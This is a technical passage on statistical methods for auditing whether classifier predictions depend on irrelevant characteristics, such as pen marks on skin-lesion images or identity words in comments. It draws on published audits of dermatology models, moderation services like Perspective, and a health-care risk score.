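QDD keeps the sign, so it shows which group gets higher predictions in each part of the range. More bins give more detail but leave fewer cases in each. With ten bins, each comparison in the example would depend on only 28 marked lesions. With one bin, QDD is the difference in means and misses the same patterns.

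### When the score is a number

If *s* is a number, such as the darkness of a mark, there are no longer two groups to compare. The monitor can instead fit a line to the log-odds of *p*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s$$

Each extra unit of *s* then multiplies the odds by $e^b$. Log-odds help because probabilities have less room to move near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.08 to 0.18 looks smaller than one from 0.61 to 0.76, but the first multiplies the odds by 2.5 and the second by 2.0. Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds. If the operator's rounding produces these values, the monitor has to cap them, and the choice of cap can change the slope.

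A straight line also misses curved relations. Suppose a third of the lesions have no ink, a third have medium ink and a third have dark ink, and the model gives these groups probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. The fitted line's slope is zero, although *p* depends entirely on the ink.

### A measure for relations of any shape

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect that relation. It compares every case with every other case, and asks whether pairs with similar *s* also tend to have similar *p*. The monitor fills one table, *K*, with the similarity of each pair's *s*, and another, *L*, with the similarity of their *p*. Then

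$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH),$$

where *H* is a matrix that subtracts the row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. If similarity is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the HSIC of the three-shade example is about 0.15. It would be about zero if shade and prediction were unrelated.

For numbers, the usual similarity function decreases smoothly with distance. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) explains that, with a suitable similarity function, the true HSIC is zero only if the two quantities are independent. The paper uses HSIC to find the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, by blacking out patches at random and measuring the dependence between each patch's presence and the output. This method needs query access, but the HSIC formula works just as well on logged outputs.

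HSIC has no units and no direction, and its size depends on the similarity function, so a value of 0.15 means little by itself. The monitor can test its significance by shuffling *s*, as with the Wasserstein distance. Computation grows with the square of the number of cases, so 1,000 lesions make a million pairs and 1.8 million comments make more than three trillion. HSIC's sensitivity doesn't help with the monitor's main problem, because it would detect the association under Model A too.

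### What yes-or-no decisions hide

An operator may release only its decisions. Suppose the clinic refers every lesion whose *p* is above some threshold, and that each lesion again gets the average prediction for its diagnosis and marking. The referral rates would be:

| Threshold | Model A: marked / unmarked | Model B: marked / unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 43% / 11% | 100% / 11% |
| 0.50 | 43% / 11% | 43% / 11% |
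| 0.65 | 43% / 11% | 43% / 0% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the two models refer the same lesions, so no analysis of the decisions could distinguish them. The ink's effect appears in the decisions only if the ink pushes some lesions' predicted probabilities across the threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by running an invented salary model on 20,000 invented job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated bug deleted every woman's postgraduate degree. QDD went from an average of $156 to −$8,677. This figure is puzzling because only a fifth of the job seekers had the degree and it was worth $20,000, which implies a drop of about $4,000. They then tried two yes-or-no measures, the difference and the ratio between the shares of men and women above a salary threshold. The difference never reached its alarm level of 20 percentage points, and the ratio reached its alarm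 level at only one of three thresholds.

This is weaker evidence for QDD than it looks. The test used a single bin, so it measured the difference in means. At the $100,000 threshold, the yes-or-no difference did move from about 1 point to −8 points, far more than chance would produce with so many people, but the alarm level was too high to detect it.

Decisions can also make a model look better than it is. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some hateful and some using the word in the friendly or proud sense of communities that have reclaimed it. One system, Google's ShieldGemma, outputs the probability that a post breaks a written policy. When they added to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose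 from 0.45 to 0.64. But the probabilities fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for hateful ones. Chance and Chang conclude that more scores fell below the threshold without the model getting better at telling the two apart. The fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, though, so there may have been a small improvement.

### Calibration and scale

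A prediction is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 70% of the lesions with a *p* of 0.7 are melanomas:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

Many deployed scores fail this test. One example comes from Perspective, a service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had people label 1,000 tweets sent to British parliamentary candidates and found that a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that Jigsaw normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, which may partly explain the gap. If a score of 0.7 is the correct probability for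 an even split, the equivalent on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic is about 0.17.

Rescaling the predictions changes some measures but not others. The next table shows the effect of two rescalings on Model A, which predicts 0.70 for every melanoma and 0.10 for every benign lesion. In the first, the operator halves every prediction. In the second, the operator assumes the predictions are based on a 50% melanoma rate and corrects them to the true rate of 20%.

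| Measure | Original *p* | Halved | Corrected to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Difference in mean log-odds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The AUC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the predictions. The correction does not change the log-odds difference, which is the slope *b* when *s* is yes or no, because it adds the same amount to every lesion's log-odds. HSIC depends on the similarity function, but a one-to-one rescaling cannot create a dependence where there was none.

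The difference in means is the least robust measure, because a nonlinear rescaling can reverse its sign. If marked lesions all get 0.5 and unmarked ones get 0.1 or 0.8 equally often, the marked average is higher by 0.05. After squaring every prediction, the marked average is lower by 0.075. Ghosh and colleagues want a measure that changes with the scale, because people can see from a gap in dollars how much is at stake. That makes sense for salaries, but less sense for a score whose units have no meaning.

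The scale of the scores matters particularly when a monitor compares operators. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven moderation systems the same 958,500 invented hateful sentences about 125 groups. The average score was 0.943 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.514 from Perspective. Sentences about "Christians" scored 0.40 higher on average than the same sentences about "woke people" on OpenAI's moderation service, but only 0.03 higher on Mistral's. The middle half of Mistral's scores spans just 0.014, which leaves hardly any room for a gap, so the smaller difference does not show that Mistral treats the groups more equally.

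If a monitor knows the outcomes of some cases, it can recalibrate *p* with a fitted curve, as Tan and colleagues did for the Chicago police score. Vidgen and colleagues did this for Perspective and cut its average squared error on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. The monitor should fit one curve for all cases, because the error may vary with the characteristic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compares Perspective's scores for identity attacks with the share of human raters who saw hate speech, using 100 posts for each of three slurs, and finds that the mismatch differs between the slurs. Fitting a separate curve for each slur would remove this difference, which is the kind an audit is meant to find.

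### Audits of comment classifiers

These measures have mainly been tested on comment moderation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2019), presents five for comments that mention an identity, such as being gay or Muslim. All five require human labels of which comments are toxic, in addition to *p* and *s*, but they need no threshold.

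Three are AUCs for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The first uses only comments that mention the identity. The second pairs harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't, and the third pairs toxic comments that mention it with harmless ones that don't. The other two, the average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label:

$$\text{AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(p_{\text{other}} > p_{\text{identity}})$$

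One measure is for toxic comments and the other is for harmless ones. Each runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that comments mentioning the identity tend to score higher. Holding the label fixed is one way to adjust for the outcome, which the next section covers.

Borkan and colleagues compared an early version of Perspective with a later one that Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias. They used 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, with 50 identity words:

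| Word | Toxic sentence without the word outranks harmless one with it: early → later | AEG for harmless sentences: early → later |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |

In the early version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. Retraining fixed most of these errors, but harmless sentences with the three words still scored higher than nearly all other harmless sentences, which an audit that reported only the AUCs would not have shown.

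They also used 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which crowdworkers had labelled for the identities mentioned. Here the improvement appeared mainly in comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most training examples. The same complication arose as with the pen marks. 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall, so even an unbiased classifier would give them higher scores on average.

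All five measures also miss a difference in one of Borkan and colleagues' simulated cases, where one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so monitors can still study those scores after the closure but can't request new ones.

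Later audits found that the problem persisted in Perspective and also affected other services. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of subtle hate speech, Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 83% of the time, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones at the threshold used. The scores held much of the information needed to separate the two groups, but applying the threshold discarded it. Google's service instead flagged too many texts. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

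The researchers also replaced identity words with their majority counterparts in otherwise identical sentences, which requires query access. Across the services, using "gay" instead of its counterpart raised the score by 0.24 on average. The swaps mostly made less difference in hateful sentences, whose scores were already near the top of the scale. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, yet swapping the identity words barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words that tend to appear in the same texts, such as "Islam", raised the scores.

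## Testing whether predictions depend on the characteristic once the outcome is known

Marked lesions get higher predictions even from Model A, because they are more often melanomas. A monitor that has the diagnoses can remove this effect by comparing marked and unmarked lesions separately within melanomas and within benign lesions.

| Lesions compared | Model A: gap in mean *p* | Model B: gap in mean *p* |
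|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 melanomas | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 800 benign lesions | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Among lesions with the same diagnosis, Model A's gap disappears, but Model B still gives marked lesions higher predictions. Model B's gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviation of *p* within each group is 0.2, the standard errors of the gaps are about 0.03 for the melanomas and 0.02 for the benign lesions, and each gap is more than five times its standard error.

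### Why a remaining gap points to the model

Reimers and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison in 2020 as a general test of whether a classifier relies on a feature. They justify it with a causal diagram of supervised learning, the usual way of training a classifier on cases with known answers. For the skin clinic, the diagram looks like this, with each arrow pointing from a cause to an effect:

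- diagnosis → training images → the model's weights → *p*
- diagnosis → other characteristics of the new lesion → *p*
- diagnosis → pen mark → *p* (?)

The monitor wants to know whether there is an arrow from the pen mark to *p*. According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, two quantities can be statistically dependent only if one causes the other or a third causes both. The prediction can't have caused the ink, because the surgeon drew it before the model ran. The diagnosis may have influenced both, but it can't explain a relation among lesions that all have the same diagnosis. If *p* and *s* are still related within a diagnosis, the only explanation left in the diagram is that the ink affects the prediction.

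This conclusion depends on the diagram being complete. If staff at one hospital draw more marks and use a camera that raises *p*, the hospital is another common cause, and sorting by diagnosis doesn't remove its effect. Later sections address this problem.

### Running the test

With a yes-or-no outcome, the monitor can run the test in four steps:

1. State the null hypothesis, which is that *p* and *s* are independent given *y*.
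2. Choose a measure of dependence, such as the difference in means or HSIC.
3. Calculate it within each outcome group. Then shuffle *s* among the cases in each group, recalculate, and repeat this 1,000 times. Marks stay three times as common on melanomas, but the shuffling breaks any other link between marks and predictions.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real value is larger than, say, 99% of the shuffled ones. The share of shuffled values at least as large as the real one is the P-value.

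The choice in the second step matters because some measures, such as the difference in means, miss a change in spread.

Reimers and colleagues first tried the method on a small network whose workings they could check. The network distinguished noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross, and they built it so that it could detect only one pattern of 3 × 2 pixels. Seven such patterns appear in every box and in no cross, and each explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the network's output. Among pictures of the same shape, however, the patterns vary only because of the noise, and the output varies with the noise in the one pattern the network detects. The conditional test identified that pattern and none of the other six, whose P-values ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

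They then tested a classifier that recognises 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. Its developers had randomly flipped the training pictures left to right, so the side an object is on should hardly affect the predictions. As expected, the test detected an effect of being in the left or right half of the picture for only one kind of object. It detected an effect of being in the top or bottom half for 25.

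A negative result is weak evidence when there are few cases. On 120 photographs of two sparrow species, the test found no dependence on the size or colour of the markings that ornithologists use to tell the birds apart. The classifier may ignore these markings, as Reimers and colleagues conclude, or the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect.

### Tests of skin-lesion classifiers

The largest application to a single problem so far closely resembles the worked example. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers from two published, prize-winning designs. They tested 23 outputs, of which nine came from models for melanoma, six from models for seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), and eight from an ensemble of networks that distinguishes eight diagnoses.

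They tested twelve characteristics. Four come from the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to separate melanomas from ordinary moles, and the researchers automated the scoring:

- **Asymmetry:** the number of perpendicular axes, from zero to two, about which the lesion overlaps its mirror image by more than 90%.
- **Border:** $4\pi \times \text{area}/\text{perimeter}^2$, which is 1 for a circle and lower for a ragged outline.
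- **Colour:** how many of six colours, such as red, black and blue-grey, occur in at least one pixel of the lesion.
- **Dermoscopic structures:** how many of five structures, such as streaks and globules, the lesion contains, according to labels from an earlier contest.

Four more features are possible sources of bias: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the area of any colourful patches next to the lesion. Age and sex came from patient records. Reimers and colleagues estimated skin colour from a 10-by-10-pixel square in the top left corner of the image.

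The last four characteristics served as controls because they carry little or no information about the diagnosis. They were the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the public archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline.

For most characteristics, the researchers used a collection of 10,015 images. They ran three tests on each combination of characteristic and output. The first, partial correlation, subtracts each diagnosis's average from *p* and *s*, then looks for a straight-line relation between the remainders. The second checks whether a decision tree can predict one quantity from the other. The third applies HSIC to the same remainders, on a random 1,000 images because of the computing cost. Reimers and colleagues counted a characteristic as used if at least two of the three tests detected a dependence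 at the 1% level:

| Characteristic | Melanoma models (of 9) | Keratosis models (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

(For dermoscopic structures, the paper's text counts one melanoma model and four keratosis models. The table follows its test-by-test results.)

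The melanoma models depend on two of the things dermatologists look at, which is somewhat reassuring. Nearly all the outputs also depend on age and on the patches. Dependence on age is not necessarily a fault, since melanoma is more common in older people, but a patch is a sticker with no medical significance. All the images with patches show benign moles, mostly from a study of children, so a model could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

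The evidence on patches is limited, though, because no melanoma in the data has a patch, so the test can compare lesions with and without patches only among the benign ones. Patches also coincide with young skin and whatever else distinguishes that study's photographs, and any of these could produce the dependence.

### How far to trust the individual tests

The controls give some idea of the false-alarm rate. The two-out-of-three vote marked 3 of the 92 combinations of control and output as used (2 according to the paper's text). HSIC alone flagged 12, when chance should produce about one. Some of these detections may be real. For instance, images from the same source have neighbouring archive numbers, so an image's number partly identifies its source.

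The way the researchers ran HSIC may also have contributed. They subtracted the averages for each diagnosis and then shuffled all the remainders together, instead of within each diagnosis. But the remainders can still reveal the diagnosis. In the worked example, the average of *s* is 0.6 for melanomas and 0.2 for benign lesions, so a marked melanoma has a remainder of 0.4 and a marked benign lesion has one of 0.8. If Model A's predictions vary more among melanomas than among benign lesions, the diagnosis also helps predict how far *p* is from its average. HSIC can detect the resulting relation between the two remainders even though Model A ignores ink.

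*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a simple example of this kind of failure, which may affect one of the skin-lesion findings. HSIC detected a dependence on dermoscopic structures for 20 of the 23 outputs, while partial correlation detected one for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that this is because lesions with many structures are harder to classify but no more likely to get any particular diagnosis. They may be right, but the shuffling could produce the same pattern. Shuffling within each diagnosis avoids this problem.

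The results also changed between studies. The 2020 paper tested one of the same classifier designs for dependence on the symmetry of the lesion's shape, and found a dependence for seborrheic keratosis (P = 0.022) but none for melanoma (P = 0.63). The 2021 paper, which used many more images and a stricter threshold, found a dependence for melanoma but none for seborrheic keratosis. The later result is probably more reliable, but the reversal is a good reason not to base an audit on one marginal P-value.

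### How dependence changes during training

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) tested networks repeatedly during training. They used three conditional independence tests, again with a majority vote, and for HSIC they shuffled within each label.

In the simplest task, only 2 of 100 input numbers carried information about the answer. Before training, the small network's output depended on 26 of the 100. That fell to three as the network learned a roughly straight boundary between the two classes, and to two once it learned a better, bent one. In a second task, a network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. Its accuracy hardly improved after the first 70 of 500 rounds of training, but the characteristics it depended on kept changing.

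For melanoma, they trained two copies of the same network on more than 33,000 images and tested after every batch whether each copy's predictions depended on the twelve characteristics from the 2021 study. One copy started from random weights, and the other from weights learned on everyday photographs. Before training on any skin images, the pre-trained copy depended on a quarter of the characteristics, while the other depended on almost none. After about 200 batches, both depended on roughly 60% of them. By the end, both depended on all four possible sources of bias.

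Both copies depended heavily on colour, which few of the 2021 models had done, but they differed on other medical characteristics. The pre-trained copy depended more on the border, and the copy with the random start depended more on dermoscopic structures. A second random start gave very similar results. Two models with the same design and training images can therefore rely on different characteristics, so a monitor can't assume that an audit of one also holds for the other.

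Penzel and colleagues conclude less from a positive test than the 2020 paper did. They take it to mean that information about the characteristic reaches the prediction, but not that changing the characteristic would change the prediction. Under this reference's definition of use, a positive test is therefore evidence of use but not proof.

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) later applied the test to two versions of a model that judges from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The original version depended on the date of the image. The test found no such dependence in a version whose unreliable predictions had been corrected, but with only 194 test images it could have missed a weak one. Both versions depended on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, which farmers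 use to judge readiness. The test doesn't show the direction of a dependence, so the researchers also plotted the predictions against each characteristic separately for ready and unready plants. A monitor could do the same with ink darkness.

### A dispute over bias in skin images

Bissoto and colleagues found striking evidence that skin-lesion classifiers rely on irrelevant details, though not everyone accepts that they do. When the researchers covered each lesion with a black box, networks could still identify melanomas better than chance. The researchers concluded that the networks must be using something other than the lesion.

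Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the size of the box reveals the size of the lesion, and that melanomas tend to fill more of the image. Using only the area of the box as a score, without a network, they separated melanomas from other lesions with an AUC of 0.72. When every box had to cover at least 70% of the image, the AUC was 0.62, compared with the 0.71 that Bissoto and colleagues had reported for networks in a similar test. The image collections differ, but lesion size seems to explain a good part of the earlier result, though perhaps not all.

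The Modena team's main experiment hid one medical feature at a time and trained new networks on the altered images. These are the AUCs for one of its two network designs, on held-out images from the public collections and on 25,849 images from the hospital in Modena:

| Images | Public collections | Modena hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Made symmetric | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Border covered | 0.96 | 0.79 |
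| Grey instead of colour | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Lesion's silhouette only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Lesions scaled to equal size | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Hiding any one feature made little difference unless it removed nearly everything inside the lesion. Bolelli and colleagues conclude that networks learn medically useful features and can still work when one is missing. They argue only that the experiments behind the strong claims are inadequate, not that the public images are free of bias.

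Their results don't contradict the conditional tests. Training a network on grey images tests how well a network can do without colour, not whether a network trained on colour images uses it. The study did not test for dependence on stickers, age or skin colour. The drop from 0.97 to 0.80 on the hospital's images is also hard to interpret. Those images contain almost no ink and no patches, so a network that had relied on either would do worse there, but so would a network that had trouble with different cameras, lighting or patients.

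### When the outcome is a number

Sorting by outcome works when there are only a few possible outcomes. If *y* is a number, such as a blood pressure or an exam score, hardly any two cases share the same value, so the monitor has no groups to shuffle within.

Shah and Peters proved that no general method can solve this problem. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible distribution in which *p* and *s* are independent given a continuous *y*, then its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5%, however many cases there are. This is no better than rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because *p* and *s* could both depend on *y* in such an intricate way that no finite amount of data would be enough to distinguish this from a direct link between them.

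The theorem requires a continuous *y*, so it does not apply to the worked example, which has only two diagnoses, melanoma and benign lesion. There, the monitor can shuffle within each diagnosis and control its false alarms. In the handwriting task, one of the three tests used by Penzel and colleagues indicated a dependence on nearly all of the 20 characteristics, which they explain by citing the theorem. But those images also had only two labels, so the theorem cannot explain the result. Either that test's approximations failed or the other two tests missed real dependence. A majority vote reduces the effect of one bad test, but three tests on the same data can all be wrong together.

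With a numerical outcome, the monitor has to assume something. Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, that assumes the monitor can predict both *p* and *s* reasonably well from *y*. For each case *i*, the monitor multiplies the two prediction errors:

$$R_i = \big(p_i - \hat p(y_i)\big)\,\big(s_i - \hat s(y_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat p(y_i)$ and $\hat s(y_i)$ are the values of the monitor's fitted curves at that outcome. The test divides the average of these products by its standard error. If *p* and *s* are independent given *y*, the result should usually lie between −2 and 2.

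In the worked example, the fitted values are the averages for each diagnosis, and the average product is 0 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B. The measure can miss effects that cancel out. If ink raised *p* by 0.10 on benign lesions and lowered it by 0.27 on melanomas, the average product would be about zero.

### The partial confounder test

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, takes another approach, which makes almost no assumptions about how the predictions behave. The monitor needs to model only how *s* depends on *y*. The *partial confounder test* has the same null hypothesis as the test of Reimers and colleagues and works as follows:

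1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts *s* from *y*, and estimate how widely *s* varies around it.
2. Rearrange the values of *s* among the cases at random, but favour arrangements that fit the curve. If older patients tend to have higher *y*, for example, they still do so after the rearrangement.
3. Calculate how much of the variance in *p* each rearranged version of *s* explains.
4. Compare these figures with the variance that the real *s* explains. The P-value is the share of rearrangements that do at least as well.

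In simulations with 1,000 cases, when a characteristic accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions, the test detected it at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the characteristic had to account for about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, except when the distributions were extremely lopsided.

Spisak applied the test to two models that make predictions from brain scans. The first predicted the intelligence-test scores of 999 healthy people. Its predictions depended on people's age group and on when in the project they were scanned, even among people with similar scores (P < 0.0001 for both). After he corrected the scans with either of two standard methods, the test detected neither dependence, and the predictions became more accurate.

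The second model predicted whether people had a diagnosis of autism from scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variance in the diagnoses but 16.9% of the variance in the model's predictions. This contrast suggests the model had learned something about the centres that had little to do with autism. The test confirmed that the predictions depended on both the centre and how much people moved in the scanner (P < 0.0001 for both).

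Both correction methods removed the detectable effect of movement but made predictions slightly worse. For the centre, the test still detected a dependence after one of the corrections (P = 0.009). An operator may sincerely believe that a standard correction has solved the problem, and a monitor with *p*, *s* and *y* can check whether it has.

Spisak also describes a *full confounder test*, which reverses the roles of *s* and *y*. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions are unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same *s*, which would mean that the model predicts the outcome only through the characteristic. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies both tests to models of sleep health.

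### Wrong and missing outcomes

All of these methods assume that *y* is correct. Suppose 10% of the diagnoses in the monitor's file are wrong, at random and regardless of ink. The lesions labelled as melanomas would then be a mixture:

| Labelled as melanoma | Really melanoma | Really benign | Model A: mean *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen mark (124) | 108 | 16 | 0.62 |
| No pen mark (136) | 72 | 64 | 0.42 |

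Model A, which ignores ink, now has a gap of about 0.20, larger than Model B's true gap of 0.15 and slightly larger than Model A's own gap before the lesions were sorted. Unmarked benign lesions are so common that the small share mislabelled as melanoma makes up almost half of the unmarked "melanomas", and these get low predictions because they are benign. The false gap among lesions labelled benign is only 0.04, because few of them are really melanomas.

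The false gap shrinks as the error rate falls, but it would still be about 0.04 among the lesions labelled as melanomas if only 1% of the diagnoses were wrong. Random errors in *y* can create false gaps, unlike random errors in *s*, which hide real ones, as an earlier section showed.

The direction of the label errors also matters. If doctors miss 10% of melanomas but never label a benign lesion as melanoma, all the labelled melanomas are real, and Model A correctly shows no gap among them. A monitor should therefore give most weight to the group with the most reliable labels, such as biopsy-confirmed melanomas. If a gap appears only in the group with doubtful labels, label errors may be the cause.

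Missing outcomes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose Model A gives half of the benign lesions a *p* of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, and this split is the same for lesions with and without ink. The clinic biopsies every lesion that a surgeon has marked, but biopsies an unmarked lesion only if its *p* is above 0.10. Among the benign lesions with a biopsy result, the marked ones average 0.10 and the unmarked ones 0.15, so ink appears to lower the prediction even though the model doesn't use it.

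### Does the outcome differ at equal predictions?

A monitor can also reverse the comparison and look at whether cases with the same *p* but different *s* have different outcomes. If they don't, then

$$P(y = 1 \mid p, s) = P(y = 1 \mid p).$$

This tests whether *p* means the same thing for both groups, and it can give a different answer from the test of Reimers and colleagues. Suppose Model A gives 0.87 to four-fifths of the melanomas and a tenth of the benign lesions, and 0.01 to all the others, regardless of ink. The averages for each diagnosis are still 0.70 and 0.10. Of the 112 marked lesions at 0.87, 96 (86%) are melanomas, compared with 64 of the 128 unmarked lesions (50%). Model A passes the first test and fails the reverse test, both because it does not use ink. Ink is associated with melanoma in this clinic, so a model that does not use it will overestimate the risk for unmarked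 lesions or underestimate it for marked ones.

The reverse test is most useful when a score decides who gets something. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used it on a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

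At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and laboratory results showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

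The score's inputs did not include race. The cause was the outcome the algorithm predicted, the patient's medical costs in the following year. The score forecast costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients face barriers to getting care and the health system treats them differently. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated their needs.

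Obermeyer and colleagues checked this explanation by training new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which removed most of the bias on one measure.

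Few outside monitors could repeat this study. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what it was built to predict, and could link each patient to later diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. A monitor with only the scores, race and health records could have found that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but would have had to guess why. A monitor with costs instead of health records would have found the score about equally accurate for both groups, and might have reported no problem.

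## Separating one characteristic from others that go with it

Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis rules out only one alternative explanation for a gap. Suppose surgeons who draw on the skin also tend to lay a ruler next to the lesion, so that a ruler is visible in 75% of the marked photographs and 25% of the unmarked ones. The operator could then be running a third model, Model C, which ignores ink but responds to rulers. For the benign lesions in the example, Models B and C might predict:

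| Benign lesions | Number | Model B: mean *p* | Model C: mean *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen mark and ruler | 120 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Pen mark only | 40 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Ruler only | 160 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 480 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Both models average 0.18 on marked benign lesions and 0.08 on unmarked ones. Anyone who scored only ink would find the same gap of 0.10 for both models and wrongly conclude that Model C responds to ink. They would need to score rulers too, which takes little extra work if an image-text model supplies the scores.

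### Regression on several scores

With several scores per case, the monitor can fit one equation to all of them:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots + b_k s_k$$

Each coefficient estimates how much the log-odds of *p* change with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The monitor can fit the equation separately for each diagnosis, or add *y* as another term. If every benign lesion gets the average in the table, Model B's coefficients are 0.93 for ink and 0 for rulers, and Model C's are 0 for ink and 2.27 for rulers.

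If the monitor leaves rulers out, the coefficient for ink becomes

$$b_{\text{ink}} + b_{\text{ruler}} \times \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the ruler score on the ink score. The second term is the *omitted-variable bias*. For yes-or-no scores, $\delta$ is just the difference between the two shares, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Model C's coefficient for ink is therefore 0 + 2.27 × 0.5, or about 1.13, which would suggest that ink triples the odds of melanoma.

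An omitted characteristic can also hide a real effect. Suppose ink added 1 to the log-odds and a ruler subtracted 2. If rulers appeared in half of the images with ink and in none of the others, the two effects would cancel out on average, and a regression on ink alone would estimate ink's effect as zero.

This formula applies to straight-line regressions. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the theory to flexible machine-learning models and shows that the bias still has a simple form.

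The same bias may explain why some classifiers respond to ink. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is associated with sex for social reasons, and a scan reveals a person's sex. A network that receives only the scan will therefore assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one with no sign of the disorder.

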